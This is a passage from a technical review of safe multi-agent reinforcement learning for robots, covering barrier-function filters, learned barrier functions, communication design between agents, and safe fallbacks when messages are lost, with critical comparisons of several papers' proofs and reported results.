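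Finally, there must always be an action that satisfies all the conditions. A robot with momentum may have to brake to avoid the robot ahead and, at the same time, speed up to avoid the one behind. The filter must also update often enough. With a margin of 4 metres and α = 2 per second, the continuous rule allows the robots to approach each other at 8 metres per second. If the software updates only every 0.6 seconds, they cover 4.8 metres before the next check, which is more than the margin.

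### Combining barriers with learned policies

A barrier filter can keep two robots from colliding in a narrow aisle but can't determine which should back up. Ahmad and colleagues leave such decisions to a learned policy, which chooses each vehicle's manoeuvre from that vehicle's own observation. A quadratic program then turns the manoeuvre into steering and acceleration. A neural network adjusts the program's settings, including how fast the margins may shrink, but can't remove the barrier conditions. The paper proves that the vehicles stay safe if they start safe and always satisfy these conditions, but it doesn't show that the program always has a solution.

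*Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the quadratic program. Its controller pairs each safety margin with an extra variable μ that must equal the margin and stay positive. The robot's state and these extra variables lie on a surface called the constraint manifold. The controller lets the robot move along this surface, cancels any motion that would leave it and corrects small deviations. The closer μ gets to zero, the more slowly it can shrink, which has a similar effect to the barrier condition.

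A learned policy gives each agent a new target position every eight steps, and the controller considers only the three nearest agents or obstacles. Training took about 9 hours because the controller uses a direct formula. A version that solves quadratic programs would have taken an estimated 137 hours.

Guo and colleagues prove that all agents stay safe in continuous time if each one starts on its surface, uses the controller and observes its neighbours' positions and velocities. A robot that moves in two dimensions can have at most two margins at zero at once, and the required action must be within the robot's physical limits. The proof also appears to have a gap. The margins include braking distance, so they change with the neighbours' accelerations, which the theorem doesn't assume agents observe.

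Another approach is to learn the barrier function itself. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions*, first train a policy with MAPPO and then freeze it. A second network, which takes nearby agents as input, learns a barrier function and a correction to each action. It trains on the actions a quadratic program would have chosen, with a penalty for breaking the barrier condition:

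max(0, −(h(s_{t+1}) − h(s_t) + αh(s_t))).

If the penalty were zero in every state and the barrier function correctly marked the unsafe states, the agents would stay safe. But training only reduces the average penalty in sampled states, so it doesn't prove that the penalty is zero in other states.

Rogalski and Welikala (2026), in *Fully Decentralized and Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Control on Networks*, go furthest in removing shared information. Their agents visit sites on a network to keep information about them up to date, and they share nothing during training or use. Each agent keeps its own map and estimates how out of date the information about each site is. "Safety" here means not neglecting any site for too long, so a filter blocks moves to sites whose estimated uncertainty is less than 90% of the highest estimate. The filter is inspired by barrier functions,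 but Rogalski and Welikala call it a heuristic and don't prove that it prevents neglect.

### Proofs and test results

None of these four methods has a reported violation rate of zero, including those with safety theorems.

| Method | Task | Number of agents | Safety result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmad and colleagues | Driving on five road layouts | 15 to 40 vehicles | 93% to 99% of vehicles arrived |
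| Guo and colleagues | Six navigation tasks with vehicles or drones | 3 | 98.6% to 99.9% of agents stayed safe |
| Deng and colleagues | Covering landmarks without collisions | Not stated | Violation rate of 3.3% |
| Rogalski and Welikala | Monitoring networks of 50 to 200 nodes | 4 | No violation rate reported |

In Ahmad and colleagues' tests, the best rival methods got between 11% and 85% of vehicles to their destinations, depending on the road layout. Their own method's failures include crashes, driving off the road and sometimes getting stuck, so the collision rate isn't clear. The vehicle model was only approximate, so the theorem didn't fully apply.

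Both parts of the method mattered. On the bottleneck road, 99% of vehicles arrived with the full method. Choosing manoeuvres at random reduced this to 65%, and randomly ignoring the road-boundary conditions half the time reduced it to 55%. With a standard controller in place of the barrier-based one, no vehicles arrived on four of the five layouts.

Guo and colleagues explain why some agents were unsafe despite the proof. The simulator moved in discrete steps, the controller considered only the three nearest objects, too many margins sometimes reached zero at once, and agents had to estimate their neighbours' states. Each of these breaks an assumption of the theorem, so the violations don't contradict it, but the safety guarantee applies only to an idealised version of the controller.

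The safety rates are also per agent. With three agents, a rate of 98.6% means up to 4.2% of runs contain an unsafe agent. Guo and colleagues tested the trained policies with up to 21 agents or obstacles, and the safety rate stayed close to 100%. If each of 21 agents were safe in 99.8% of runs, up to 4.2% of runs could still contain an unsafe agent.

The controller alone was fairly safe but often got stuck. In a task where the agents had to form a line, 96.9% stayed safe without the learned policy, but only 48.2% also reached their goals. With the learned policy, 99.7% stayed safe and 85.8% succeeded.

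Deng and colleagues describe their method as having "zero-violation" safety, but their results contradict this. MACPO had a lower violation rate than their method, at 2.3%, while MAPPO-L had 8.4% and plain MAPPO 31.2%. The learned barrier let agents cover more landmarks than MACPO did, 83% compared with 73%. It isn't clear what the violation rate measures, because the paper defines it as one minus the share of landmarks covered, which doesn't match the reported figures.

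Rogalski and Welikala report that average uncertainty was 26.3% lower with decentralised agents than with a centralised version of their algorithm. However, the decentralised agents did worse by the paper's own idea of safety, because their longest gap between visits to a site averaged 1,177 steps, compared with 322 for the centralised version. The best central controller does at least as well as separate agents, so the lower uncertainty isn't evidence that agents are better off without shared information. The centralised version probably learned poorly, and the researchers trained it with only one random seed, compared with three for the decentralised agents.

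## Communication between agents

An operator can give the robots radios so that each can use what its teammates see as well as what it senses itself.

### When agents share everything

At the extreme, every robot sends every observation to all the others. *Scalable Planning and Learning for Multiagent POMDPs* (2014) states that this communication must be free of noise, costs and delays. All the robots then have the same history, so the team's problem becomes a single-agent POMDP. Each robot can run the same belief update and joint policy, and carry out its own part of the joint action. Some of the state may still be hidden, but the robots can do as well as a central controller that receives all their observations.

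*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) proves that holding information back can't help such a team. A team that shares everything can work out what its members would have said under any other communication rule, and then act as they would have acted under that rule. The paper also compares how hard it is to find the best policy over a finite number of steps.

| What the agents observe | Free communication | No communication, or messages at a price |
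|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees the whole state | P-complete | P-complete |
| Their observations together determine the state | P-complete | NEXP-complete |
| Their observations together leave some of the state hidden | PSPACE-complete | NEXP-complete |
| Nothing | NP-complete | NP-complete |

(P-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms.) Free messages change the problem's difficulty only in the middle two rows. In the first row the agents already know everything, and in the last they have nothing to tell each other. If messages carry a penalty, the problem is as hard as it is without messages, because the penalty may be too high for the agents to send any. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* notes that the penalty can represent bandwidth, the work of computing a message, or the risk of revealing information to competitors.

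Full sharing also produces a very large POMDP. If each robot has ten possible observations, three robots have 1,000 joint observations and ten robots have 10 billion.

### What a message must distinguish

Robots can often manage with much less than full sharing. Lin and colleagues give a sufficient condition for imitating the expert in Theorem 2 of CESMA. Let c_i be the messages agent i receives, as a function of the other agents' observations. The condition is that c_i differs whenever two joint observations have the same o_i but the expert acts differently. Agent i can then work out the expert's action from o_i and c_i, which removes the clashes that make imitation fail.

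Suppose robot 1 waits at the blind corner, where it always has the same observation, and robot 2 is in one of three situations.

| Robot 2's situation | Expert's action for robot 2 | Expert's action for robot 1 |
|---|---|---|
| About to enter the crossing | West | Wait |
| At a shelf | North | East |
| On its charger | Wait | East |

Robot 1 needs only one bit from robot 2, "coming" or "not coming". But the condition, as printed, compares joint actions, which differ in every row, so robot 2 would have to send three different messages.

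One bit is enough here because robot 1 is always at the same corner. Robot 2 doesn't know what robot 1 sees, so its messages have to work for every observation robot 1 might have. If robot 1 could be at either of two corners, robot 2 would have to distinguish "approaching the first crossing", "approaching the second" and "neither".

The theorem doesn't provide a way to find suitable messages. Lin and colleagues train the messages by passing each receiver's imitation error back through the receiver's network and into the sender's. In a version of the speaker-and-listener task with three possible goals, the speaker needs three different messages, and the agents learned them almost immediately. Messages in these tests arrive one step late, whereas the theorem assumes they describe the current observations. The delay is harmless when the goal never moves, but it would matter for a robot approaching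 a crossing.

### Choosing whom to listen to

If a robot can listen to only a few teammates, it matters which ones. Dobbe and colleagues let agent i receive the measurements of k other nodes and choose the set S that maximises

I(u_i*; x_i, {x_j : j in S}),

the information that these measurements and the agent's own carry together about the central action u_i*. By the rate-distortion argument from earlier, this choice gives the smallest lower bound on the agent's error.

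The best partner isn't always the one whose measurement correlates most strongly with the required action. In a Gaussian example with ten measurements, the agent observes x₁ and should add x₉, which correlates strongly with the action but only weakly with x₁. To put numbers on this, suppose the agent's own measurement has a correlation of r₁ = 0.6 with the action. For a second measurement with correlation r₂ to the action and r₁₂ to the first, the two together explain a share

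(r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

of the action's variance. On its own, the agent leaves 64% unexplained. A neighbour with r₂ = 0.7 and r₁₂ = 0.9 reduces this to 51%, because it mostly repeats what the agent already knows. A neighbour with r₂ = 0.6 and r₁₂ = 0 reduces it to 28%.

Communication partners also have to be chosen as a set. Suppose a robot must wait when exactly one of two teammates is loading, and only then, and each teammate independently loads half the time. Knowing one teammate's status doesn't help the robot decide whether to wait, but knowing both is enough.

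The rule has a serious safety weakness because it measures information about the action but ignores how harmful a mistake would be. Suppose teammate A's position determines which of two equally good aisles the central policy picks, and teammate B's position determines whether the robot must stop to avoid a crash, as it must on 1% of visits. A provides about 1 bit per visit and B about 0.08, so a robot that can hear only one of them would listen to A.

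Dobbe and colleagues' best-known result involves no communication between agents. They simulated an electricity network in Arizona with 129 nodes, 53 of which had a controllable device. Using only local measurements, the devices kept every voltage within its limits and came within 0.15% of the central optimum on average, and within 1.6% at worst. Local measurements evidently provide nearly enough information in that network. They tested their method for choosing communication partners on a smaller network, where it gave lower errors than random choices did on average. They didn't compare it with a simple rule such as choosing the nearest nodes.

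### Learning messages that reproduce a central policy

In *Decentralization of Multiagent Policies by Learning What to Communicate*, Paulos, Chen and colleagues (2019) train messages and actions together. They build one large neural network for the whole team and train it to match a central expert. Each agent's part of the network turns its observation into a short message, adds up what it decodes from everyone's messages, and picks an action. After training, they split the network at the messages so that each robot carries its own part. Because the decoded messages are summed, their order doesn't matter and the team can change size.

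The test was a game in which defenders move around the edge of a circle and try to catch intruders before they get inside. The expert sees everything and assigns defenders to intruders. Each defender knows only its own position and those of the intruders it can see.

| Defender's view | What it lacks | Message size for near-expert results |
|---|---|---|
| 360° | The other defenders' positions | One 8-bit number |
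| 180°, facing outwards | The other defenders' positions and some intruders | Two 8-bit numbers |

Without messages, both versions did poorly. It makes sense that one number is enough with a full view, because an 8-bit number can mark 256 positions on the edge of a circle of radius 1. These are about 0.025 apart, and a defender can catch an intruder from 0.1 away. The trained defenders used the number to report their own positions, not those of the intruders, which everyone could see.

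The 180° result is more surprising because the method assumes that the agents' observations together determine the state, but here some intruders may be visible to no agent. With the learned messages, teams of up to nine, the largest size in training, still performed close to the expert, and larger teams of up to 15 gradually fell behind.

*Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions* (2024) also starts from a policy computed for full sharing, but has the agents exchange suggested actions.

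### When planning with messages is tractable

Agents can also learn when a message is worth sending. *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (Liu, You and Zhang, 2026) examines under what conditions an algorithm can learn this efficiently. In its model, agents share some information automatically and can choose to share more at a penalty.

An information structure describes who knows what, and when. It is quasi-classical if, whenever one agent's decision affects another agent, the second agent knows everything the first knew when it decided. Sharing all observations with a one-step delay meets this condition. If robot 1 blocks an aisle, robot 2 can notice the blockage one step later at the earliest, and by then it has received the observations behind robot 1's decision. A two-step delay fails the condition, because robot 2 could run into the blockage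 before it received those observations. Witsenhausen's problem also fails it, because controller 2 depends on what controller 1 did but never learns x₀.

Liu and colleagues prove that several assumptions are needed by showing that the problem can be hard when one of them is missing, even if the others hold.

| Assumption | Worst case without it |
|---|---|
| The automatic sharing is quasi-classical | PSPACE-hard |
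| Agents decide what to send using only information that everyone already has | NP-hard |
| Agents neither share nor use past actions that had no effect on the state | NP-hard |
| Whichever agent is left out, the others' observations can statistically distinguish any two beliefs about the state | PSPACE-hard |

If the joint observations are also informative enough and the agents' choices at each step are easy to coordinate, a planner can get within any fixed distance of the best reward in quasi-polynomial time. The proof builds on the common-information approach and covers eight patterns of sharing, including the one-step delay. The assumptions make the shared belief independent of the agents' earlier strategies, so the planner doesn't have to consider every past strategy.

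Two of these assumptions are awkward for warehouse robots. Under the second, a robot may send what it has just seen at a blind corner, but it can't decide to send a message because of what it has just seen, which rules out warnings sent only in an emergency. The fourth requires the remaining agents to have at least as many possible joint observations as there are states. Two robots on a 10 by 10 grid have 9,900 pairs of positions, so each robot alone would need at least 9,900 possible observations, but a robot that sees its own cell and the four around it has fewer than 500.

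The experiments used two small benchmarks, each with 20 training runs per setting. Observations always arrived after one step, and agents could accept a penalty to share them sooner. The scores are rewards minus the penalties for messages.

| Problem and number of steps | No extra sharing | Cost 0.1 per item | Cost 0.05 | Cost 0.01 | Full sharing, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger, 4 | 1.32 | 1.33 | 1.44 | 1.54 | 1.57 |
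| Dec-Tiger, 10 | 3.31 | 3.37 | 3.51 | 3.69 | 3.87 |
| 3 × 3 grid, 4 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| 3 × 3 grid, 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 0.15 |

Lower penalties for sending messages generally helped. But on the grid with ten steps, full sharing without a penalty scored far lower than no extra sharing. The problem itself can't explain this, since a team can always ignore extra information. The learning algorithm must have found a poor policy there, perhaps because it had many more shared histories to handle.

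### Links that come and go

A delayed message is still useful, but robots have to allow for what may have changed since it was sent. Suppose robots move at most one cell per step. If robot 2 is two cells from the crossing according to a fresh message, robot 1 can enter, because robot 2 can't get there in the same step. If the message is three steps old, robot 2 may now be three cells closer, so robot 1 can enter only if the reported distance was at least five cells.

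*A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) describes a model in which communication links work only some of the time. Agents with a working link pool their memories and follow a joint policy, while an agent without one follows a local policy until its link returns. The chance of a working link can depend on the state and the agents' actions, so a robot might drive out from behind a steel shelf to get a signal. The model includes no communication, full communication, fixed delays and messages that carry a penalty as special cases. Finding the best policy is NEXP-complete.

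Their exact planner shows how much of the benefit of full communication survives.

| Problem and number of steps | No communication | Some communication | Full communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, 10 | 15.18 | 34.72 | 60.51 |
| Firefighting, 5 | −7.07 | −7.07 | −6.98 |
| Medical evacuation, 7 | 3.27 | 6.36 | 6.62 |
| Mars rovers, 6, beacons at drill sites | 18.62 | 20.06 | 20.07 |
| Mars rovers, 6, beacons at survey sites | 18.62 | 18.62 | 20.07 |

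In the evacuation problem, where aircraft and boats carry patients to hospital, partial communication recovers 92% of the gap between no communication and full communication. In the rover problem, the amount recovered depends almost entirely on where the beacons are.

### What robots should do when messages stop

Al-Husseini and colleagues' model lets each agent act differently when its link is down, which requires the agent to know that the link is down. But a robot that receives no message often can't tell whether its teammate sent none or the message was lost.

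In the version of the two-door example where agent 1 looks first, agent 2 may leave both doors shut. With the earlier code that uses fewer signals, agent 1 signals only for "left", and silence means "right". With another code, agent 1 sends "left" or "right" every time, and agent 2 leaves the doors shut if it hears nothing. Let p be the chance that a signal is lost.

| Code | Average reward | Chance of opening the dangerous door |
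|---|---|---|
| Silence means "right" | 9.5 − 55p | p/2 |
| Silence means "leave both shut" | 9 − 10p | 0 |

The first code earns a higher average reward when fewer than about 1.1% of signals are lost, so a planner that maximises expected reward would choose it. At a loss rate of 1%, agent 2 would then open the dangerous door in one run out of 200. Under the second code, a lost signal reduces the team's reward but never causes harm.

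Sending each signal several times makes losses rarer, but a shelf or a jammer can still block every copy. Paulos and colleagues suggest dropping messages at random during training. This may improve a policy's average performance when messages are lost, but it guarantees nothing about any particular run. A hard constraint must hold in every run, so the robot needs a fallback that is safe without any messages.

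The robot also has to start the fallback early enough for it to work. With the speed and brakes from the barrier example, a robot needs 2 metres to stop, so it must begin braking 2 metres before a crossing unless permission to enter has already arrived. Stopping inside the crossing could be the wrong response, so the permission has to last until the robot has left.

Its teammates must also allow for the fallback. After robot 2 gives permission, it can't be sure robot 1 received it, and an acknowledgement can get lost too. Robot 2 should therefore stay out of the crossing until it receives a message that robot 1 has left or no longer needs the crossing. If that message is lost, robot 2 waits at an empty crossing until robot 1 repeats it. Factored shields need the same precaution because they rely on a shared monitor. A robot that loses contact must have a safe default action, and the monitor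 must keep treating every cell the robot could have reached as occupied.
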